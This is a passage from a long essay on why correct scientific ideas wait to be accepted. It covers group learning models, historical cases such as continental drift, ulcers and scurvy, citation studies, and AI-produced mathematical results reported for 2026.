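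Later tests suggest that the models relied on broad patterns in the literature more than on anything like a neuroscientist's understanding. Luo's group trained a tiny model of 124 million parameters on neuroscience papers alone, and it matched the human experts. Models trained on text with its letters in reverse order also did well. Combining the experts' judgements with the models' still gave better results than the models alone.

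Forecasting has since worked in other fields, including machine learning. In 2024 Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and their colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, matching or beating human forecasters, and were just as accurate for studies unpublished when the model was trained. However, it exaggerated the size of the effects. Scientists could use such forecasts to decide which experiments are worth running.

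### When bias helps the group

A scientific community can reason well even if its members don't. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who all pursue the most probable theory may do worse as a group than if they divided their efforts among competing theories.

Suppose theory A has a 70 per cent chance of being right and its rival B has a 30 per cent chance. Ten scientists each choose one to work on, and anyone who works on the right theory has a 30 per cent chance of proving it. If all ten choose A, the group has a 68 per cent chance of success. If six choose A and four choose B, the chance rises to 85 per cent, because the last few people working on A add little.

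Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce such a division. If all ten scientists work on A, each has about a 6.8 per cent chance of winning the credit. A scientist who switches to B has a 9 per cent chance, since nobody else is working on it. If everyone cares only about credit, eight will end up on A and two on B, which gives an 81 per cent chance of success. Stubbornness can have the same effect. Four scientists who wrongly believed B was the better theory would produce the ideal division without intending to.

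The philosopher Kevin Zollman made a related argument about communication in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one, in repeated rounds:

1. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better.
2. They observe how their own patients do and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose again.

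Anyone who goes back to the old treatment learns nothing more about the new one. If everybody shares all their results, an early run of bad luck can persuade them all to abandon the new treatment at once, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected groups usually reached agreement faster than groups with fewer connections, but they settled on the worse treatment more often.

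A simpler version shows how large the effect can be. The old drug cures 50 per cent of patients. Doctors know that the new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent, and they start out 77 per cent confident that it is the better drug. Each cure multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so a doctor gives up on the new drug once she has seen three more failures than cures. If the new drug really is better, a doctor working alone has about a 30 per cent chance of giving up on it. Ten doctors who share every result before treating the next patient always have the same beliefs, so they also have about a 30 per cent chance of abandoning the better drug for good. If they share nothing, about three of the ten will give up, but others will almost certainly keep gathering evidence that could later change the minds of those who did.

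Now suppose all ten doctors share their results, but one is stubborn and starts out 98 per cent confident that the new drug is better. She keeps using it until there have been ten more failures than cures. The chance that everyone abandons the better drug falls from 30 per cent to under 2 per cent, because her results can persuade the others to return to it. But if the new drug were the worse one, a stubborn doctor working alone would give it to 50 patients on average before stopping, compared with 15 for an ordinary doctor.

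Philosophers have found limits to this benefit. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the treatments are nearly equally effective and there are few scientists or little data. Zollman himself found that stubborn scientists in a poorly connected group can keep disagreeing for too long. In later models by Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor, moderate confirmation bias (a tendency to discount evidence against one's own view) improved group learning, but strong bias made it worse.

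These arguments show that removing bias from individuals could harm science if nothing replaced it, but not that bias is the best way to get variety. Kitcher's scientists could work on B while believing it has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. Zollman's doctors go wrong because they never use a treatment to learn about it. A better reasoner would keep a small trial of the new drug going after the odds had turned slightly against it. In practice, people rarely spend ten years on a theory they think is probably false, and nobody has the authority to assign them to it. A laboratory that directed many AI researchers could assign some of them to B.

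### Which biases still do harm?

Stubbornness helps when scientists are stubborn about different theories, because it keeps rival theories from being abandoned. But mistakes that they all make don't cancel out. Trusting small samples, setting error bars too narrow and preferring positive results are shared mistakes, and none of them protects a rival theory. A small study is more likely than a large one to miss a true effect, and so to discourage the scientist who was right.

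Bias in reviewers is also worse than bias in researchers. The stubborn doctor helps her colleagues only because they see her results. Mahoney's reviewers could have stopped unwelcome results from reaching anyone else, which would make a false consensus harder to correct.

AI systems have some of the same faults. Bao and colleagues' models hardly ever proposed null hypotheses and seldom rejected weak ideas. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that leading models were severely overconfident in early 2025, when they often scored below 10 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The exam's makers found that these models usually expressed high confidence in their wrong answers. Scores have since risen enormously, but a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

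AI analysts also disagree about the same data. In early 2026 Martin Bertran and his colleagues repeated the many-analyst design with AI agents. The agents' conclusions varied widely and shifted when the researchers changed the underlying model or its persona. This is a danger if someone reruns the analysis until it gives the answer they want. But researchers can also use AI agents to easily run hundreds of analyses and report them all, which took human teams months.

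AI may provide less variety than people. Elliot Kim and his colleagues compared many language models in 2025 and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A thousand copies of one model could therefore abandon a good idea together, like Zollman's fully connected doctors, unless someone gave them different starting points.

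But machine biases are easier to measure and correct than human ones. Mahoney had to compare different reviewers, because a person who has read one version of a paper can't judge the other independently. An editor can give each version to a fresh copy of the same model, see how far the scores differ, and adjust for the difference or retrain the model.

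## How long do correct ideas wait, and why?

Scientists sometimes ignore or reject a correct idea for decades. To judge whether a better reasoner would have accepted it sooner, we need to know what evidence people had at the time.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossil plants and land animals are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Glaciers also once covered parts of India and Africa that are now hot. Until about 1967, most geologists did not accept that continents move.

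Geologists who rejected continental drift had some good reasons. Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also claimed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by ten metres or more a year, hundreds of times too fast.

But his critics had no better explanation for the fossils. Many thought land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Gravity measurements had already shown that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a large bridge of continental rock should have stayed up. By about 1930, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a more plausible mechanism for drift, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust. By then, a better reasoner would probably have thought drift at least as likely as its rivals, though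 far from certain.

Much stronger evidence came in the 1950s from the magnetism of old rocks, which preserves the direction of the magnetic pole when they formed. European and North American rocks gave different positions for the pole, and assuming the Atlantic had once been closed removed most of the difference. A better reasoner could have accepted drift on this evidence by the late 1950s, about ten years before most geologists did.

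Geologists might also have had the evidence sooner. In 1926 the Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested using rock magnetism to test continental drift. Instruments of the time could measure only strongly magnetic rocks such as lava, and hardly anyone tried the test even on those. This may have delayed the acceptance of drift more than any misreading of the evidence did.

### Stomach ulcers

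The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes a large share of ulcers of the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the gut below the stomach), but for most of the twentieth century doctors blamed acid and stress.

In 1940 two American doctors, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, found spiral bacteria in 13 of 35 stomachs that surgeons had operated on. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked at more than 1,000 stomach samples, found none, and suggested that the earlier samples were contaminated. Interest then faded. If a third of stomachs contain the bacteria, chance can't explain finding none in 1,000 samples, so either Palmer was right about contamination or the two studies had used different methods. Freedberg and Barron had used a silver stain that makes the bacteria easy to see, and Palmer had not. Trying the silver stain on fresh samples would have taken little effort.

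Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, noticed the bacteria again in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall grew them in 1982. Two years later they reported finding them in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers. But more than half of their 100 patients had the bacteria, including many without ulcers, so doctors could reasonably suspect that the bacteria merely settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, which gave him an inflamed stomach but no ulcer.

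Marshall and his colleagues published a much more convincing trial in 1988. Within a year of healing, ulcers came back in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacterium and 21 per cent of those who had got rid of it. In 1994, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. A better reasoner would have accepted the idea about six years earlier, when the trial came out.

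Researchers could have run the decisive test of antibiotics for ulcers much sooner. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. He ran no controlled trial, so other doctors had little reason to believe him, but they could have run one themselves. A trial in the early 1960s might have saved 25 years or more, although finding a combination of drugs that worked would have taken some luck.

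### Scurvy

Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, once killed more sailors on long voyages than anything else. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* describes four English ships that sailed for India in 1600. The crew of one got lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men died of scurvy on the other three. In 1617 the surgeon John Woodall recommended lemon juice in a manual for ships' doctors.

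In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on 12 scurvy patients, two per treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty after six days. If the treatments had made no difference, the chance of these two recovering best would have been one in 66. Since citrus was already a well-known remedy, the result should have made it the leading candidate for a cure. But the navy did not order a regular issue of lemon juice until 1795, 42 years after Lind published.

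The historian Ulrich Tröhler, writing for the James Lind Library, thinks the navy's medical board acted reasonably for the first thirty of those years. It received a great many proposed cures, and Lind also recommended vegetables that probably did little good. He advised preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin. Captain Cook then kept his crews healthy with fresh food wherever he could land, but gave much of the credit to malt.

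All this justified doubt, but the navy could have resolved it by giving fresh or properly preserved lemon juice to some ships and not others. Such a trial in the 1750s might have saved about 40 years. When a fleet physician, Gilbert Blane, asked for lemons in the 1780s, the Admiralty replied that his evidence was weak and lemons were too expensive, according to Hektoen International, a medical history journal. The navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810, after the navy had adopted lemon juice.

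The navy later lost the cure for scurvy. On his blog Idle Words (2010), Maciej Cegłowski describes how it switched in 1860 from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the West Indies. People called the juice of both fruits "lime juice", and limes are more acidic, which many thought was what prevented scurvy. Steamships had made voyages so short that nobody noticed any difference until 1875, when a British Arctic expedition suffered badly from scurvy despite its lime juice.

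The failure led some doctors to decide that citrus had never worked and that scurvy was poisoning by bacteria in badly preserved meat. This theory correctly predicted that explorers who ate fresh bear meat would stay healthy. Robert Scott relied on it in the Antarctic, where his men got scurvy. Doctors recovered the right explanation only after 1907, when two Norwegian researchers gave guinea pigs a disease like scurvy by feeding them only grain. They were lucky to have chosen guinea pigs, because most animals make their own vitamin C.

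Cegłowski argues that the evidence didn't clearly favour any theory until people had the concept of a vitamin. But a doctor who supported the poisoning theory had already considered whether preserving food removes something that prevents scurvy, and dismissed the idea as "a delusion". That idea explained the bear meat just as well as the poisoning theory did. It also explained why scurvy had almost disappeared from Haslar, which was hard to understand if citrus didn't work.

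Existing records were enough to raise suspicion about the limes. An Arctic expedition of 1850 had carried lemon juice and avoided scurvy for two years. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) compared that expedition with the one of 1875 and tested the juices on animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. The official inquiry after 1875 could have made the same comparison between expeditions from the navy's own records, then tried both juices on ships' crews. A better reasoner might have recovered the cure about 30 years earlier.

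### Papers that become famous late

Three famous cases can't tell us how common such delays are. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in the citations of 22 million papers. They gave each paper a score:

score = sum, over each year up to the peak, of (*L* − *c*) ÷ max(1, *c*)

Here *c* is the number of citations in that year, and *L* is the number there would have been if citations had risen in a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. A paper that nobody cites until it gets 20 citations in its tenth year scores 90. If those citations come in its fiftieth year instead, it scores 490, which puts it in the top 1,000.

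The scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to extreme cases. Chance doesn't explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, compared with at least 1,700 for the real citations. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 top-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

A late burst of citations doesn't always mean that scientists missed something. The second-highest score belongs to a 1958 method for making graphite oxide, which became popular around 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and chemists wanted ways to make it. Chemists in 1958 lost little by ignoring the method. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on summarising many variables with a few rose sharply around 2002, but statisticians had been using the technique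 for decades, often without citing him. The list therefore includes ideas that became useful late, ideas that were credited late, and some that people should have used sooner.

It also leaves out good papers that nobody has rediscovered. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) repeats an earlier finding by Anthony van Raan that the chance of a late burst of citations drops rapidly the longer a paper goes almost uncited. This could mean that most of the remaining papers have little value, or that people stop looking at old papers. We can't tell which from citation counts alone.

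### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Researchers have found little evidence that older scientists accept major new theories more slowly than younger ones. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the related idea that a famous scientist's presence keeps other people out of a field.

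"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It used keywords to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the increase came from people who were new to the subfield. These newcomers drew on newer work from elsewhere, and the increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent.

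The stars did not usually block newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous rival. This would be an institutional shortfall, because an outsider with a good idea may be right that challenging the star will harm their career.

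It is less clear how much science lost. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions and did not generally overturn its conclusions. Their total output didn't rise, so they must have written fewer papers on other subjects. The stars had also built up many of these subfields. The study is good evidence that one person's presence can affect which ideas a field explores, but it doesn't show that the stars were holding back correct ideas.

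### Do large fields stop noticing new ideas?

Correct ideas may also wait longer when more papers compete for attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they argue that overloaded readers fall back on papers they already know. They also argue that when many new ideas arrive at once, none gets enough attention to spread.

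| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that displace earlier work in later citations | 49% | 13% |

The second row suggests that in a large field a paper gets noticed almost at once or not at all. This is bad for ideas like Wegener's, whose support built up slowly.

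Some of the pattern may have simpler causes. In a small field, even the most cited papers get few citations, so luck alone can change their ranking from year to year. In a large field, the counts are high enough to keep the ranking stable. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other explanations. They also point out that the most cited paper in molecular biology has been the same every year since 1982, though the field isn't stagnant. The paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, so biologists keep citing it whatever else they discover.

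Human genetics provides more direct evidence of neglect. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists still overlook highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible reasons include the lack of earlier work to build on and the career risks for young researchers who study them.

### Swanson's method and its successors

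Sometimes nobody has rejected an idea because nobody has put it together. Don Swanson called such ideas "undiscovered public knowledge", and his link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome is the standard example. *EpiphaNet* describes how he found it:

1. He searched for papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal.
2. He searched the literature on those blood properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's.
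3. Some of these papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

Swanson concluded that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people with the ordinary form of the syndrome, but not for those whose symptoms came from another disease. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how he used the same approach to link magnesium with migraine.

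The method is harder to automate than it sounds because almost any two medical subjects share some linking term. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by how many links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. In a different test, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used machine learning to discard irrelevant links and raised fish oil from 128th to 45th. A laboratory would still have had to consider 44 other candidates first. The links to fish oil were in the published papers, but picking it out from the other candidates still took good judgement.

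Newer AI systems have had some success at this. In February 2020 researchers at the company BenevolentAI searched an AI-built map of the medical literature for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. In a later British trial of 8,156 hospital patients, 12 per cent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

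In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for drugs against liver scarring. He tested three of its suggestions and two of his own on lab-grown human liver tissue. Two of the three AI suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to show that the system has better judgement than Peltz, and a drug that works on tissue may still fail in patients.

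The same system proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already confirmed this explanation in the laboratory but had not yet published it. An earlier paper by the team contained an important part of the answer, so the achievement is smaller than it first appeared. Still, the system put together a correct hypothesis from published work.

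### The ideas that deserved to be ignored

All these examples are a biased sample, because we remember ignored ideas that turned out to be right, and laboratories are more likely to publicise AI suggestions that worked. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* sorts findings by whether they are valid and whether scientists accept them. Continental drift was valid and ignored for decades, while the stress theory of ulcers was an error that became accepted. The largest group may be wrong ideas that scientists ignored, but few people write the history of those ideas.

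Some of these wrong ideas had evidence much like Wegener's. A few geologists explained the matching coastlines by proposing that the Earth had expanded and split its crust apart, and their colleagues were right not to believe them. Doctors, too, have sometimes not been sceptical enough. In 1962 the American surgeon Owen Wangensteen announced that he could treat ulcers by freezing the stomach. Doctors did this to thousands of patients before a controlled trial in 1969 found it no better than a sham treatment. Urging doctors in the early 1960s to be more open to new ulcer treatments would have been good advice about antibiotics but bad advice about freezing.

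Scepticism can therefore be sound even when it delays a correct idea. Suppose scientists receive 1,000 unorthodox ideas, of which ten are right, and a good judge approves 80 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge will approve eight right ideas and about 50 wrong ones. Each approved idea then has only about a 14 per cent chance of being right, so scientists would be correct not to believe any of them yet.

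People could still test all the approved ideas, which takes about seven tests for each correct idea found, compared with 100 if they chose ideas at random. If a test costs little and a correct idea would save many lives, seven tests are well worth running. The slow testing of lemon juice and antibiotics therefore looks like a real failure, even though many of the doubters reasoned well about the evidence they had.

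To measure the shortfall properly, researchers would need a complete list of the ideas people proposed at some date, including the forgotten ones. Judges who didn't know the outcomes would rate each idea on the evidence available at the time. Language models trained only on older text could help, if their makers can keep later knowledge out. Researchers would also have to test a random sample of the ideas that nobody followed up, to estimate how many were right.

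Scurvy would be a good place to start. If enough of the proposals sent to the navy's medical board survive, chemists could work out which remedies contained useful amounts of vitamin C. Historians could then check whether anything in the proposals would have helped a careful reader tell the good remedies from the bad.

The closest existing study, published by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero in 2015, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The papers the journals rejected were cited less on average than the ones they accepted, so the editors' judgement was better than chance. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Citations are only a rough sign of whether a paper is right or important, but the study at least includes rejected papers that deserved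 little attention as well as those that became famous.

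## What do AI results in mathematics show that people had missed?

With continental drift, ulcers and scurvy, it is hard to separate the ideas people missed from the evidence they lacked. Mathematics is a cleaner test, because a proof needs no experiments and builds on published definitions and theorems. If an AI system settles an old conjecture with tools published decades ago, lack of evidence did not stop people from settling it themselves.

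Mathematical answers are also unusually easy to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. For the same reasons, we can learn little from success in mathematics about sciences where researchers have to wait for new observations.

### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that this only put them level with the world's best high-school students. Olympiad problems take hours rather than years to solve, and somebody already knows the answers. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that AI models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required".

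On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Litt was one of nine mathematicians who then wrote a shorter version of the proof. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems, and in October it released results on several hundred problems at once.

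On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard formula's estimate. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10,000 trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 150 million. The strongest earlier result, from OpenAI's October release, allowed an error of something like 100 trillion.

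Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

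On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator (the equivalent of a matrix) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry) similarly maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Per Enflo had found one on a more general kind of space in the 1970s, but nobody had found one on a Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the formal proof is about Hilbert space and that three separate programs accept the proof.

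### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

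OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts, which that average leaves out, cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

| | Number | Share of problems tried | Cost of each, with failures included |
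|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| Full solutions | About 234 | 5.9% | $1,700 to $17,000 |

The real total could be higher. Failed attempts may have run for longer, OpenAI may have tried some problems several times, and at least one result took far more computing than the rest. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI can spread over the model's other uses. Still, $4 million would employ only about 30 mathematicians for a year at $130,000 each, and they could not have expected to solve more than 200 such problems in that time.

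The people who wrote the prompts seem to have contributed little to most of these solutions. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes doing much the same with models that anyone can use, by pasting in a published problem, perhaps adding some encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

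### How many famous problems fell?

OpenAI chose its own problems, so its success rate may not apply to mathematics as a whole. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The new pace is equivalent to 64 a year, roughly 70 times the earlier rate of less than one a year.

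Counting mentions is a crude measure of importance, because many papers mention a conjecture only to assume it is true. The list may also favour problems that were still open recently, since these have had longer to collect mentions as open problems. But neither flaw is likely to explain most of a 70-fold increase.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can sometimes come from trying many possibilities until one works, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. OpenAI's release had a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results.

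### The missed step in the unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points are one unit from four others. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If one unit equals √65 grid steps, a point well inside the grid is one unit from 16 others, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions.

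A distance of √5 steps gives eight partners, √(5 × 13) gives 16 and √(5 × 13 × 17) gives 32. Each new prime doubles the number of partners, provided it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. But the grid has to be wider than the distance, so a new prime *p* also multiplies the number of points needed by about *p*. That factor is 17 for the second doubling and 89 for the tenth such prime. Because the factor keeps growing, the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

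Number theorists treat the grid as the whole numbers of a *number field*, a system of numbers made by extending the fractions with the solutions of an equation. The field's *degree* is the number of dimensions that its whole numbers fill. The square grid comes from a field of degree 2. Fields of higher degree give grids in more dimensions, which are then projected onto the plane. If you choose one field and keep adding primes, each doubling still needs more points than the last.

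OpenAI's model instead kept the set of primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, single this out as a novel ingredient. It works only if the field's whole numbers don't become too thinly spread as the degree rises, which they do in most sequences of fields. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had discovered infinite towers of fields in which the spread stays the same. For a field of degree 2*d* in a suitable tower, there are fixed numbers *A* and *B*, both greater than 1, such that roughly:

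number of points: *n* ≈ *A*ᵈ

partners per point ≈ *B*ᵈ = *n*ᶜ, where *c* = log *B* ÷ log *A*

With the invented values *A* = 100 and *B* = 1.1, *c* is about 0.02, so the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1.02. This is a small improvement, but any fixed power above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

The central tool had therefore existed for 62 years. Some useful supporting work was newer. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which quantifies the improvement, also cites papers from 2007 and 2021. Specialists in the geometry of points rarely use towers of number fields, and number theorists had little reason to study this problem. Most people who worked on it also seem to have believed the conjecture, so few tried to disprove it. Kitcher's argument for dividing effort between rival theories applies here, because a few stubborn doubters might have found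 the counterexample much sooner.

### Old tools and new constructions

Other solutions also used existing tools in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick for studying manifolds, which are curved spaces of any dimension. He replaces the manifold with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He recognised this trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, these solutions depended on published work that nobody had connected to the problem. The model also had to make the trick work in a complete proof, whereas Swanson only had to suggest a link.

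Sometimes the advance came from abandoning the usual plan. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They hoped to prove the same for solutions in fractions by finding a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof doesn't use such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

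At least one proof seems to contain something more original. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction.

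The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on a method that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for proving a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. His method uses a function that equals zero many times over at each solution, which mathematicians can check by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he guided Claude to a promising situation by analogy with a simpler case. Claude then suggested a very long chain of known transformations called theta lifts, each of which plays the role of an extra zero.

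Nobody has sorted all 372 October results by originality. In the cases that experts have described, most of the tools were old, and the new part was usually a connection between them or a different strategy. The Unique Games and Riemann proofs suggest that AI can also develop new tools when the old ones aren't enough.

The number of attempts explains why OpenAI had hundreds of results to release, but not how a few hours of computing could solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Persistence on a single problem helps. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that is no longer Google's best, on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it arrived at the same central design as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, which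 may have influenced how they set up the run. Even so, OpenAI's success looks less like a fluke because a second system found the same design.

### Did mathematicians simply not look?

There are far more open problems than mathematicians with time to work on them, so people may have missed many solutions only because no one seriously looked for them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, estimates how many mathematicians have seriously attempted each one. The lowest estimate is 2–4 and the highest is 50–100.

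The number of failed attempts at a problem is evidence of how hard it was for the people who tried. Suppose each serious attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. Four attempts would all fail 81 per cent of the time, so the problem may stay open just because few people have tried it. Seventy-five attempts would all fail only 2 per cent of the time, so if that many have failed, the problem was probably much harder for those people than a 5 per cent chance suggests.

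Mathematicians had already put a lot of effort into many of the October problems. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists five papers on problems in percolation theory, which studies how random connections form large networks. He had worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s and failed to solve them. Xiaolei Wu, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory among the October problems. He had tried one of them many times with the help of ChatGPT.

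The release also covers 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). OpenAI therefore got results on at least 18 per cent of the top 500 problems it tried, compared with about 8 per cent of the other 3,500. If AI mainly solved problems that people had neglected, we would expect a lower rate for the top 500. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because language models rather than mathematicians made the ranking, and OpenAI may have spent more effort on famous problems.

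The model also didn't need an enormous amount of thinking for each result. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro produces 1 to 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). A person talking at 150 words a minute would need two weeks to ten months of full-time work to say that much. The comparison is loose because people don't think only in words, but specialists had collectively spent far longer than ten months on the best-known problems.

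More attention probably explains a good part of the success on obscure problems, but much less of the success on famous ones. There, the model may have an advantage partly because it was trained on more mathematics than any person has read. A team with the right mix of specialists could have had some of this advantage, but nobody knew in advance which specialists to bring together.

### Which problems did AI get to try?

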